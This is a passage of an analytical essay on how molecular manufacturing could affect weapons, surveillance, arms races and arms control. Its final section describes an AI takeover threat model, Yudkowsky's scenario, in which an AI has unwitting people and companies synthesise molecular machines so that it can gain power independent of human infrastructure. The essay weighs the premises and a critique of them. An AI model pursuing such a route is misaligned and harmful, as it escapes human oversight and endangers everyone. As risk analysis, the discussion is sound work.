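Very small autonomous machines would be the most novel weapons. Phoenix and Treder compare them to land mines, because they could lie in wait, and to cluster bombs, because they could scatter over a wide area. An army might use them to make a town or an airfield unusable without destroying it. Tiny motors, sensors and computers are hard to make as a single unit in ordinary factories, and a nanofactory would remove that difficulty. Developers would still have to write the software. Phoenix and Treder note that controlling a motor in a real robot is much harder than pasting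 one into a design file, and they expected software to take most of the development effort. AI has since reduced that effort, but the machines would still need field tests.

When Phoenix and Treder wrote, nobody seemed to have published a detailed study of weapons made by molecular manufacturing, so these effects are informed guesses. They thought that if the technology came as late as 2040 or 2050, other technologies would already have many of its strengths. Ukraine has bought millions of drones made in ordinary workshops and electronics factories, which is an early sign that they were right.

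### Nuclear weapons

Open Philanthropy guessed that two of the most worrying military products would be new types of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. Cheaper centrifuges would make one step towards a bomb easier. A government would still need the uranium, people with the expertise to run a plant and build a weapon, and enough secrecy to finish before other countries intervened. In *Digital Manufacturing and Missile Proliferation*, an article for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Hallex (2013) reached a similar conclusion about 3D printers and computer-controlled machine tools. These machines could make enrichment equipment easier to produce, but a weapon would need just as much fissile material as before.

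Making that material is also the step that inspectors watch most closely, because it usually requires large plants or gives off detectable traces. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe a race between technologies that help a country hide a nuclear programme and technologies that help others find it. They score the race as

relative advantage = *P* − *D*,

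where *P* is the ability to hide and *D* is the ability to detect. They set *P* at 20 and *D* at 50 today, which puts the detectors 30 points ahead. Allison and Herzog chose those numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured either one.

Their assumptions about growth are more informative. Companies keep improving AI and manufacturing for commercial reasons, so *P* rises steadily. Governments tend to improve detection in jumps after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. If *P* gained five points a year on *D*, it would catch up in six years. Nanofactories could make cheap sensors as well as cheap centrifuges, but they would raise both numbers only if governments bought the sensors before a crisis prompted them to.

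Some writers also fear that nuclear-armed states would build enormous arsenals, but these states could already build far more warheads than they have. The world's total peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and is now around 12,000. The United States had more than 31,000 in 1967 and keeps fewer than 4,000 today. These declines are good evidence that a lack of factories isn't what limits the American and Russian arsenals, but weaker evidence about other countries. China has roughly doubled its stockpile since 2020, and Pakistan and North Korea may be building about as fast as they can afford to.

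In a 2023 post for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Michael Aird and Will Aldred rated 17 developments that might increase nuclear risk. Molecular manufacturing was the only one they rated "high" for importance and the only one they rated "low" for likelihood. The importance rating assumes that the technology arrives, so the two ratings partly offset each other. They describe the post as a quick and incomplete starting point.

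### A preview from 3D printing

Hallex wrote mainly about missiles. Printers and automated machine tools could make many of the components, and design software would reduce the need for skilled designers and machinists. Experienced engineers would still have to assemble the components into a working missile. A nanofactory that assembled the parts it made would remove much of that work too, so it would be a bigger change than printing. The thousandth printed copy also costs as much as the first, whereas nanofactories could become cheaper as they multiplied.

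More immediately, North Korea could send a customer design files instead of missile parts that a navy can intercept. Embargoes would also become less effective. Iran bought F-14 fighters from the United States before its 1979 revolution, and a shortage of spare parts later grounded most of them. Hallex expected that a country in Iran's position could scan the old parts and print new ones.

Experience since then suggests that printing guns helps most when people have no other supplier. After Myanmar's 2021 coup, some rebels fought with partly printed ones, but many switched to conventional weapons once they could get them. Nanofactories might not follow this pattern if their products were better than anything on the market.

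### Who would gain the most?

The electricity each kind of user could spare gives a rough idea of how much that user could make. The amounts of power in this table are assumptions.

| User | Electricity | Output per day at 20 MJ/kg | Main remaining obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10 kilowatts | 43 kg | Explosives, testing, skill in using the weapons |
| Terrorist group | 1 megawatt | 4.3 tonnes | Secrecy, trained crews |
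| Smaller state | 1 gigawatt | 4,300 tonnes | Tested designs, scarce elements |
| Leading state | 100 gigawatts | 430,000 tonnes | Training, transport, scarce elements |

Leading states would still make the most weapons, ten million times as many as a person at home. But they already have arms industries, so a smaller state that now imports its weapons might gain more relative to its present strength. Armed groups that control territory could also gain a lot. From late 2023 the Houthis in Yemen attacked Red Sea shipping with missiles and drones, many of them from Iran, and trade through the Suez Canal fell by about half within months. With nanofactories, such a group would depend much less on a sponsor.

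Phoenix and Treder go much further, arguing that many actors, including individuals, could obtain the means to kill everyone who lacked protection. They reason that a fully automated factory could build any weapon in its repertoire for an unskilled owner, although using the weapon might take skill. They don't calculate how one person could do so much damage. Forty-three kilograms of familiar weapons a day wouldn't be nearly enough, so the claim depends on new weapons that are far more destructive for their weight, or on a person building a large private power supply without anyone noticing.

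If such weapons did exist, the number of owners would become very important. When each of *N* owners independently has a probability *q* of using them in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

The total risk is about 1% a year if ten governments each pose a one-in-a-thousand annual risk, but 63% if a million private owners each pose a one-in-a-million annual risk.

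The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of danger "easy nukes". *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* summarises it as a technology so destructive and easy to use that somebody will almost certainly devastate civilisation with it, unless governments become much better at preventing this. Hanson's reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes Bostrom's caveat that arguing that the hypothesis is true was not a primary purpose of his paper. The idea explains why easy access to such weapons would be dangerous, but it doesn't show that nanofactories would provide them.

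### Would attack be easier than defence?

In 2008 Phoenix and Treder called the balance between attack and defence one of the biggest unanswered questions. But in the 2014 conversation that GiveWell wrote up, Phoenix said attack would be much easier than defence because of the scale, quantity and variety of the weapons that nanofactories could make.

Large attacks are especially hard to stop when the defender has to fire each shot before seeing whether earlier ones hit. Suppose an interceptor destroys an incoming drone 80% of the time. With one interceptor per drone, an average of 200 out of 1,000 drones get through. With five per drone, the average falls to 0.3, but the defender needs 5,000 interceptors. If the attacker could target any of 20 cities and the interceptors can't move between them, the defender needs 100,000, or 100 for every drone.

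Good sensors greatly reduce the number of interceptors needed. A defender who can see which shots missed, and has time to fire again, uses an average of only 1.25 per drone. A mix of drone types is harder to defend against, because an interceptor that stops one type may be useless against another.

The war in Ukraine shows that mass production can help the defender too. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, while the long-range drones Russia fires at Ukrainian cities cost tens of thousands of dollars. Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. Nanofactories might narrow such price differences further, since the cost of their products would depend mostly on materials and energy. Phoenix's conclusion is therefore plausible for a surprise attack with an unfamiliar weapon, but much less certain for a long war in which both sides can adapt.

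Phoenix also saw reasons for hope in the fact that people have not pursued many of the dangerous uses of biotechnology, and that petrol never became a major threat as a weapon, though it might have sounded terrifying before anyone sold it. The petrol comparison is comforting only if the damage one person can do is limited, as an arsonist's is. Difficulty is part of the reason people have not misused biotechnology more. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks still failed. A factory that took no skill to use might remove part of the protection that difficulty provides.

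Phoenix and Treder suggested a research organisation that would develop defences and publish them freely, so that countries could protect themselves without their own large military research programmes. The organisation might also attract scientists who would otherwise design weapons. But an attacker could read the same publications and look for gaps in the defences.

### Ruling without informers and soldiers

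In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and 180,000 informers in a country of 16 million, or one for every 60 people. A system like this depends on people who can lie, leak secrets or quit.

Sensors and computers could replace most informers. A continuous voice recording at 16 kilobits per second fills about 63 gigabytes a year, so recording 16 million people for a year would take about a million terabytes. At $20 per terabyte, the disks would cost $20 million, so storage is already affordable. AI could then transcribe the recordings and search them for signs of dissent. Nanofactories would mainly help by making hidden sensors cheap enough to put everywhere. Phoenix and Treder acknowledge that powerful enough computers would probably be developed without nanofactories.

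Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, recount a scenario in which a government makes millions of tiny, disguised devices to spy on foreigners, then uses them at home in the name of security. The scenario is believable because using the devices at home requires no new equipment.

Police and soldiers are harder to replace. In December 1989 Romania's army changed sides, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell within days. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the parliament building. Phoenix and Treder expected cheap robot "soldiers" that could occupy territory, some under remote control and some partly autonomous. With remote-controlled robots, a ruler would still depend on operators, who can refuse orders just as soldiers can. With autonomous robots, the ruler would depend on a much smaller group of programmers, technicians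 and commanders, though any one of them might be able to sabotage the whole force.

Developing robots that could police a city would take much longer than making them in large numbers. One robot for every 100 people in a country of 50 million is 500,000 robots. If each weighed 100 kg, a one-gigawatt site could make them all in 12 days at 20 MJ per kilogram, or in just under four months at 200 MJ per kilogram.

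Most rulers also need people to work and pay taxes, which gives strikes their force. A general strike would achieve little in a country whose factories run without workers. Phoenix and Treder warn that rapid automation could make large numbers of people economically superfluous and therefore easier to oppress.

The economist Bryan Caplan, in another chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. In Caplan's view, the Soviet and Chinese systems softened because new leaders saw that freer countries were richer and happier, and were unwilling to continue the old policies. Cameras can't easily identify officials who hide such doubts and behave loyally.

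This is a strong argument about cameras, but Caplan doesn't consider robot soldiers. They would protect a ruler against mutiny and revolt, but they wouldn't guarantee that the next ruler shared the same beliefs. An automated dictatorship might therefore be very hard to overthrow from below but still change when its leader died.

Citizens could use the same sensors against the state. Umbrello and Baum call this "sousveillance" and give the example of people filming police violence on their phones. Cheaper and smaller cameras would make abuses harder to hide. But a recording protects people only if a court, a free press or an electorate can act on it, so the benefit would be greatest in countries where repression is already difficult.

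### One government for the world

Phoenix and Treder worry that a reasonable wish for safety could lead to "destructive global governance." If any unrestricted nanofactory could make powerful weapons, most governments would want to keep the factories away from their own citizens and from hostile foreigners. A government that feared attack might also want to disarm its rivals, and permanent disarmament would require an authority that could impose its rules on every country. That authority might emerge from war, arms control or existing international bodies.

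They see two opposite dangers in a world authority. It might become oppressive or forbid so much that humanity stagnated, or its rules might be badly designed and provoke a backlash. The backlash would be especially dangerous because years of restriction would have left few people with experience handling hostile uses of the technology.

Caplan agrees that world government is the most dangerous political development, since a totalitarian one would have no freer neighbours to embarrass or overtake it. But he thinks a country is very unlikely to seize the world through a nanotechnology breakthrough, because modern communications would prevent it from keeping a monopoly for long enough. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and the United States didn't use it to conquer anyone. That precedent is less reassuring if nanofactories can quickly double in number, because a government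 might then need much less than four years to seize the world.

### Adding up the benefits and harms

Umbrello and Baum tried to weigh these dangers against everything else the technology might do. They judged each consequence by how much it would help or harm people now and in the future, and wrote the total value as

*V* = *G* + *ε* + *M* + *Σ* + *A* + *S* + *X*.

The letters stand for general wealth, the environment, military affairs, other surveillance, AI, space travel and everything else. The estimates cover only whether each effect would be good or bad and roughly how large it would be, without numbers.

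| Sector | Umbrello and Baum's finding | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| General wealth | Good, modest | Extra goods add less to the lives of people who are already rich |
| Environment | Good, very large | Cheap solar power and removal of carbon dioxide |
| Military affairs | Tentatively good | Nuclear disarmament outweighs harm from rogue actors |
| Other surveillance | Unclear | Security conflicts with privacy and freedom |
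| AI | Bad, possibly large | Faster computers leave less time to make AI safe |
| Space travel | Good | Lighter and cheaper equipment |

They concluded that the technology might be beneficial overall, mainly because of its environmental benefits, but that the evidence didn't allow a definite answer. The formula also ignores interactions between sectors. For example, cheap solar panels would help the climate and power a larger weapons industry.

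Umbrello and Baum argue that governments increasingly prefer precise weapons to very destructive ones, and that cheap precision weapons would let nuclear states deter attacks without risking a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and harvests fail. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* also mentions weapons that pose less danger to humanity as a possible benefit. But Russia, which has fired thousands of precision missiles and drones at Ukraine since 2022, still widened the circumstances in which its official doctrine allows nuclear use in 2024. A country may also keep its nuclear weapons because it fears an enemy's precision weapons.

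They thought better surveillance might persuade terrorists to give up because an attack would probably fail. This "deterrence by denial" could work even on groups with no territory to threaten. They weighed this benefit against the danger of a global dictatorship but reached no conclusion, partly because people disagree about how much privacy is worth.

The military balance depends heavily on how many dangerous groups there are. Umbrello and Baum expected a good result partly because few groups want to cause global destruction. Suppose disarmament cut the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1% to 0.5%. If 1,000 groups had weapons that could do similar harm, a one-in-200,000 yearly chance of each group using them would cancel the gain.

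## Would it cause an arms race, and could controls prevent one?

If several rival countries could build nanofactories, an arms race would be likely. Its danger would depend mainly on how quickly the factories could double in number. If they doubled in hours or days, a country that started slightly late would be far outnumbered until its rival ran out of electricity, but if doubling took a year, a lead of a few weeks would hardly matter. Controls could probably stop most private owners from making weapons, but none of the proposed controls would reliably stop a powerful government that was willing to cheat.

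### What a head start is worth

Strategists call an arms race unstable if a country gains a lot by building faster than its rival, and a crisis unstable if a country gains a lot by moving first. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud argued that self-copying factories would cause both kinds of instability. Gubrud imagined copying times as short as 15 minutes, and pointed out that each round of copying a country missed would leave it outnumbered by roughly another factor of two.

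If two countries have identical factories and one starts earlier, its advantage is

2<sup>lead ÷ doubling time</sup>.

| Head start | Doubling time of 10,000 seconds | Doubling time of one day | Doubling time of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1.3 to 1 | 1.03 to 1 | Almost none |
| One day | 400 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.002 to 1 |
| One week | Power runs out first | 128 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 |
| 30 days | Power runs out first | A billion to 1 | 1.06 to 1 |

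Gubrud thought that an advantage of only a few to one might guarantee the success of a surprise attack. A three-to-one advantage requires a lead of about 1.6 doubling times, which is 4.4 hours at Drexler's target speed, 38 hours if factories double daily, and 19 months if they double yearly.

Small differences in quality also compound. If one country's factories double every day and the other's every 1.1 days, the first country will have 6.6 times as many after a month, even if they start together.

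Gubrud expected several countries to develop the technology at about the same time, because developing it a few years early would cost far more than following. He may be right, but with daily doubling, even a week's lead would be enormous. The first country with a nanofactory would probably have at least some months before anyone else had one, since the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years despite Soviet spying.

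### How the follower catches up

Limits on power and cooling would prevent the largest ratios in the table from lasting. Suppose two equal countries each have one gigawatt to spare, use 20 MJ to build each kilogram, and start with a single 1 kg factory that doubles every 10,000 seconds. The leader's factories use the whole gigawatt after 2.2 days. A follower that started a day later has one four-hundredth as many factories at that point, but has the same number a day after that.

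By then the leader has spent a day making weapons. It has 4,300 tonnes of them and the follower has none. From then on both countries produce at the same rate, so the gap stays at 4,300 tonnes while the ratio shrinks. Two days after reaching its power limit the leader has twice as many weapons as the follower, and after ten days it has 11% more. In general,

gap in weapons = lead × daily output at the power limit.

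The doubling time doesn't appear in this formula. Faster copying opens the gap sooner but doesn't make it bigger once both countries have reached the limit.

Even with a 4,300-tonne gap, the leader could do a lot of damage. That is equivalent to 430,000 drones of 10 kg, more than a quarter of the number Ukraine bought in 2024. The leader has at least a three-to-one advantage until 36 hours after it reaches its power limit, which is long enough for a surprise attack if it already has the crews and launch sites. If that attack destroyed half the follower's power stations, the follower could never catch up by building at home. With a 30-day lead, the gap would be 130,000 tonnes, or 13 million drones.

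Countries with unequal power supplies would have different reasons to strike. Suppose a small country with one gigawatt starts 30 days before a large one with 100 gigawatts, and both double their factories daily. The small country is ahead until day 59, when the large one overtakes it within hours of switching its factories to weapons. The small country's government could see this coming and might attack while it still had more weapons. Gubrud described this case and the opposite one, in which an established power attacks a newcomer that is growing alarmingly fast.

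### Could rivals count each other's weapons?

Treder (2005), in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, argued that the fear of nuclear retaliation and countries' dependence on trade had prevented a third world war. Treder expected nanofactories to weaken both. In particular, governments would find it "nearly impossible to know" how much war-making capacity a neighbour might soon have.

A country could not completely hide its capacity to make weapons, because its rivals can estimate how much electricity it has to spare, which limits its output. But its actual output could be anywhere from zero to that limit, and cautious planners in rival militaries would prepare for the maximum. Their build-up would then alarm the first country, even if neither side had intended to start an arms race.

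In the conversation GiveWell wrote up, Phoenix added that weapons and defences might change too quickly for governments to rely on nuclear-style deterrence. This deterrence works when each side can be fairly sure that enough of its weapons would survive an attack, and a government can't be sure of that if it has never seen its rival's newest weapons.

Treder also expected far more countries to have nanofactories than have nuclear weapons. Nine nuclear-armed countries form 36 pairs that might come into conflict, while forty countries with nanofactories would form 780. Many of those pairs would have no quarrel. Treder conceded that uncertainty about an enemy's strength can make governments cautious as well as aggressive.

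### When would a leader attack?

A government with a temporary lead also has to consider how likely war is if it waits. Let *A* be the value of attacking now, *B* the value of fighting later and *C* the value of lasting peace, on a scale from 0 for total defeat to 1 for an easy victory. Attacking looks better than waiting if the chance of a later war is greater than

(*C* − *A*) ÷ (*C* − *B*).

Suppose a government values peace at 0.95, attacking now with a large lead at 0.9, and fighting later on equal terms at 0.5. It would then do better to attack if the chance of a later war were above 11%, so a government that put that chance at one in five would have a reason to attack. If the rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons, the values of fighting now and later might fall to 0.3 and 0.2, and the threshold would rise to 87%. These values are only illustrative, but they show why nuclear weapons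 might keep the peace even when one side had many more drones.

Gubrud accepted that nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology was very advanced, and doubted that politicians would risk attacking a large arsenal. The danger would come later, if a country could shelter its whole population underground, mass-produce interceptors and sabotage enemy missiles with tiny machines. Gubrud thought the shelters might take only days to build, but giving 100 million people five cubic metres each would mean removing over a billion tonnes of rock. Interceptors would also have to be almost perfect, since stopping 99% of 1,000 warheads would still let ten through.

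Missile submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to destroy because they are hard to find. Gubrud expected swarms of small sensors to expose them. Placing a 10 kg sensor in every square kilometre of ocean would require 3.6 million tonnes of sensors, which would take eight days to make at 100 gigawatts or more than two years at one gigawatt. A leading state could therefore make the sensors, but they would still have to detect submarines, send signals through seawater and survive attack.

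The same swarms might make a crisis at sea more dangerous. If two countries' machines share a stretch of ocean, the typical distance between enemies falls with the cube root of their number. A thousand times as many machines would be a tenth as far apart, and each side would have about a tenth of the warning before an attack. Gubrud thought the incentive to strike first was clearest in the oceans and space, because neither side can keep the other at a distance there.

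Problems with fielding weapons would reduce the value of a lead only in some cases. If both countries take 100 days to get a new drone into service, the leader is still one day ahead. But if a bottleneck keeps each country from fielding more than 10,000 drones a day, a one-day lead amounts to 10,000 drones instead of 430,000.

Rivals might also have years of warning, unless a government developed nanofactories in secret. Phoenix thought a secret programme might take as little as ten years, and could hire competent chemists whose absence from the journals nobody would notice. But ten years is a long time to keep a secret, and Soviet spies were reporting on the Manhattan Project well before it tested a bomb.

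An arms race therefore seems much more likely than a sudden war between nuclear powers. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies would have more to fear.

### Sabotage as deterrence

A rival could try to stop the leader before it got far ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that this threat already restrains countries from racing for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any country that tries to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would begin with spying and hidden sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb data centres or power stations.

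Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a wider war. They also recommend inspections, which would let rivals leave ordinary AI services alone. They doubt that a country could protect its project by moving it underground, because construction could take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre and the project could still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

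Nanofactories would give rivals a similar motive for sabotage, but they would be a much worse target because the surviving factories could build replacements. Destroying 99.9% of a country's factories would set it back by about ten doublings, which would take ten years if the factories doubled yearly or ten days if they doubled daily. Saboteurs would do better to attack things that take longer to replace, such as power stations and chemical plants, or the research programme before it produced a working factory.

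Phoenix feared that a government might devastate a rival's technological base, or impose very intrusive surveillance, to keep the rival from developing nanofactories. Such an attack can backfire. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear programme.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their version as potentially stable. Stability requires countries to agree roughly on which projects are threatening. This is already difficult with AI, and it would be harder with a factory that could quickly switch from making solar panels to making missiles.

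### Factories that make only approved products

Drexler suggested in *Engines of Creation* that most people should get assemblers that could make only certain things. A modern version might work like a phone that runs only approved apps. An authority would test each design and digitally sign it, and the factory would reject unsigned files.

This would prevent most individuals and many armed groups from printing weapons, but it wouldn't restrain a government that controlled the signatures. Governments also don't always respect their own safeguards. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, writes that the American armed forces resented the code locks they had to put on nuclear weapons from the 1960s, and may have set the codes to all zeros.

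Owners could also make approved parts and assemble them into something no authority had approved. A bigger problem is that the restriction has to hold in every factory, because any copy of an unrestricted factory would also be unrestricted.

A physical limit would be harder to evade than a software one. Freitas and Merkle describe microscopic robot arms that build more arms, but only while somebody supplies power, control signals and parts made with chip-making equipment. An authority that controlled the supply of one such part could decide how many factories existed. This might work well against smugglers and terrorists, but it would fail against a state that could make the part itself.

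In *Safe exponential manufacturing*, Phoenix and Drexler recommended a narrower rule, a ban on anything resembling a dangerous self-copying nanomachine. Governments would give up almost nothing by accepting that ban, but it would have little effect on an arms race. They considered weapons the greater problem, one for arms control. Drexler (2004) complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that fear of runaway machines had drawn attention away from strategic competition.

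### An international authority

Phoenix argued in *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) that some kind of international administration would probably be necessary, partly to prevent a black market in nanofactories. Treder agreed that doing nothing would lead to an arms race, but thought a worldwide halt to research was impractical and would sacrifice too many benefits. Their organisation, CRN, favoured making restricted factories widely available, so that fewer people would have a reason to develop unrestricted ones.

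An authority of this kind could reduce smuggling and reassure countries without factories, but it would need the consent of the countries that had them. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international ownership. The Soviet Union refused, in part because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working. Nanofactories would raise the same problem, because the leading country would have little reason to give up its lead and its rivals would have little reason to trust it.

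Inspectors would also have to work much faster than they do now. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material within about a month. If a hidden 1 kg factory doubled daily, inspectors would have to search every possible site at least every 16 days to find it before it grew into 100 tonnes of factories. At Drexler's target speed, they would have to search every 46 hours. If factories doubled yearly, a search every 16 years would be enough.

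### Watching feedstock, power and heat

If inspectors could measure what factories consumed, they wouldn't need to look for individual factories. Gubrud pointed out that the most threatening thing about a nanotechnological build-up is its mass, and that countries could verify a promise not to make so many weapons by letting treaty partners monitor their territory.

Detecting large sites looks feasible. A one-gigawatt site using 20 MJ per kilogram takes in at least 4,300 tonnes of feedstock a day, or about 140 lorry loads of 30 tonnes. It also needs a cooling system as large as a power station's. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites could easily detect undeclared data centres, and a nanofactory site that size should be just as visible. Inspectors could tell it from a data centre because a data centre doesn't need thousands of tonnes of hydrocarbons a day. Telling it from an ordinary petrochemical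 plant would probably require an on-site inspection.

Small sites are much harder to find. A one-megawatt workshop needs only one lorry load of feedstock a week, much like any other small factory. A government could split a gigawatt among a thousand such workshops and keep the same total output.

Cheating would be possible even at a site fully open to inspectors. Nuclear inspectors compare the material that enters a plant with the material that leaves it, and nanofactory inspectors could do the same. But a one-gigawatt site handles about 1.6 million tonnes a year, so a 1% measurement error could hide 16,000 tonnes a year, enough for 1.6 million drones.

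Legal factories would be an even bigger weakness. A country could make solar panels under inspection for years, then expel the inspectors and load the files for weapons. A one-gigawatt site would produce its first 4,300 tonnes of weapons within a day. Gubrud warned that even the threat of violence could make countries withdraw from a weak agreement in a crisis. Monitoring could therefore show that a country had no huge arsenal today, but a treaty would also have to limit civilian factories to give much assurance that the country wouldn't have one a week later.

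### Banning weapons in advance

Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist, argued for preventive arms control in *Military Nanotechnology* (2006). Under this approach, governments would assess a new kind of weapon before any army had it, and would limit or ban it if it threatened existing treaties, military stability or people. His proposals included strict limits on very small mobile robots.

A ban like this would discourage open production, exports and training exercises, all of which an army needs to use a weapon on a large scale. It would do less to prevent secret stockpiles, since machines that small are easy to hide.

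Governments have banned weapons in advance. A 1995 protocol prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people, and the Red Cross praised it for coming before the weapons were used in battle. But few armies wanted such weapons, and some have since developed lasers that only dazzle.

Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, few people want it, and a single body can decide and enforce the rules. Bans on small, cheap technologies that spread easily and that many parties want tend to fail. Molecular manufacturing currently depends on specialised laboratories, but a mature nanofactory could fit on a desk and almost everybody would want one, so a ban would be easiest to enforce before the technology worked.

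That is also when governments know least about what to ban. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, complain that writers on the subject focus on extreme outcomes and skip the intermediate technologies, which leaves nobody with practical steps to take. Gubrud's preferred first step is a treaty against placing weapons in orbit or targeting objects in space from the ground. It avoids the problem because it doesn't mention nanotechnology and would apply however a country made the weapons.

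### Developing defences first

Sandberg recommends speeding up technologies that reduce a danger instead of relying only on attempts to slow the dangerous ones. One practical advantage is that a single funder can develop a useful defence, whereas any government can undermine a ban by ignoring it. For nanofactories, defences might include sensors that detect tiny machines, cheap interceptors and power grids that are hard to destroy.

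Sandberg concedes that the approach fails in zero-sum contests, and military rivalry is often zero-sum. Shelters and interceptors protect people from attack, but they also let a government attack with less fear of retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972 because they recognised this danger. The safest things to develop first would be those that don't make attacking easier, such as reliable equipment for monitoring feedstock.

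Phoenix told GiveWell in 2014 that it would be safer for hobbyists and academics to develop the technology openly than for a government to develop it in secret. Phoenix had previously thought otherwise. Open development would be slower and more public, so no country would be likely to get far ahead. But it would also give many more people the knowledge to build unrestricted factories. Phoenix wanted a group of experts to consider whether the technology was too dangerous to develop openly before anyone promoted that approach.

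### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

The most relevant negotiations today concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. On 21 November 2026, the 128 countries in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to draft an international instrument on these weapons, starting in 2027. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the countries put off deciding whether the instrument will be legally binding until the drafting is finished.

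The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Campaigners counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the text still required the experts to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted.

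The decision does go a little further than the previous mandate, from 2023, which asked the experts only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the new mandate a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that it wasn't a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

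Løvold concludes that countries that want a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster bombs did that in 1997 and 2008, and got strong treaties that the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty without the leading powers would be of limited use in preventing an arms race between them.

The new instrument may also not limit how many weapons a country can build, because the talks are about how weapons choose and attack targets. A country could keep a human operator in charge of every strike, obey all the rules on autonomy, and still build ten million drones.

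## Would an advanced AI need it to gain power?

An advanced AI probably wouldn't need molecular manufacturing to gain power. If it could do all the work people do, it could have ordinary robots build mines, power stations and weapons factories, without any new chemistry. But if molecular manufacturing worked, the AI might need much less time and far fewer people, and anyone trying to stop it might have days or weeks to act instead of years.

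### Yudkowsky's scenario

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky claims that a sufficiently capable AI with some connection to the outside world could easily become powerful "independent of human infrastructure". The usual example is nanotechnology. The AI would design molecules that assemble themselves into a simple machine, order them from companies that already make custom molecules, and get somebody who doesn't know their purpose to do the laboratory work. The first machine would build better ones, until the AI had machinery that could copy itself and needed no human suppliers.

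Some of the premises concern AI and others concern chemistry.

| Premise | Concerns | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is far better than people at science and engineering | AI | AI beats experts at some research tasks |
| It tries to gain power against people's wishes | AI | Disputed |
| It can get people and companies to do the early work | AI | Plausible, since companies fill orders from strangers every day |
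| It can get the chemistry right with few experiments | Both | About half of AI-designed proteins work at a simple task |
| Soft molecular machines can build stiff ones | Chemistry | Nobody has done it |
| The stiff machines can copy themselves and make most products | Chemistry | Living cells copy themselves but make a limited range of things |

If no series of materials leads from soft machines to stiff ones, even the most intelligent designer will fail to build a nanofactory that way. But if such a series exists, an AI might find it much sooner than people would.

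In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the website for their 2025 book, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the chemical premises mainly with examples from biology. Algae, for example, are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double in number in less than a day. Ribosomes make proteins, some of which build other materials, such as bone.

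Evolution produced all this despite being a poor designer. It can't plan ahead, and even a mutation that gives a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. In the giraffe, a nerve between the brain and the throat runs down the neck and back up because it was inherited from fish, where it took a direct route. Evolution also relies on proteins, whose folds are held together by forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Yudkowsky and Soares think that random mutations could more easily improve loosely held structures, and that an engineer could choose stronger ones.

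This is a good argument that molecular machines could be better than nature's, but a weaker argument that anybody could develop a nanofactory starting from proteins. Bone is the most relevant example, because Jones doubted that soft machines could ever build hard ones. But a cell grows bone as a bulk material, without controlling where each atom goes, and a nanofactory's bearings and robot arms would need that control.

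Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times faster than people, and don't expect experiments to slow it down much. At that speed, ten years of thinking would take about nine hours. Laboratory time would then limit how fast it made progress, and nobody knows how much of that time better reasoning could replace.

### Titotal's critique

The most detailed criticism came in 2023 from titotal, a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations and consulted Moriarty. Titotal reviewed the record of the Nanofactory Collaboration, which had hoped for commercial nanofactories by 2030. All its listed publications appeared to be theoretical. Its only experimental team, Moriarty's, gave up on diamond after ten months. The diamond surface was so hard to image that the team couldn't have told whether a transfer had worked.

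One proposed tool looked doubtful even in theory. It was supposed to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, but taking the pair back required about 1 electronvolt less energy than leaving it there. The tool failed four times out of five in simulations. In a later, more advanced simulation, it succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

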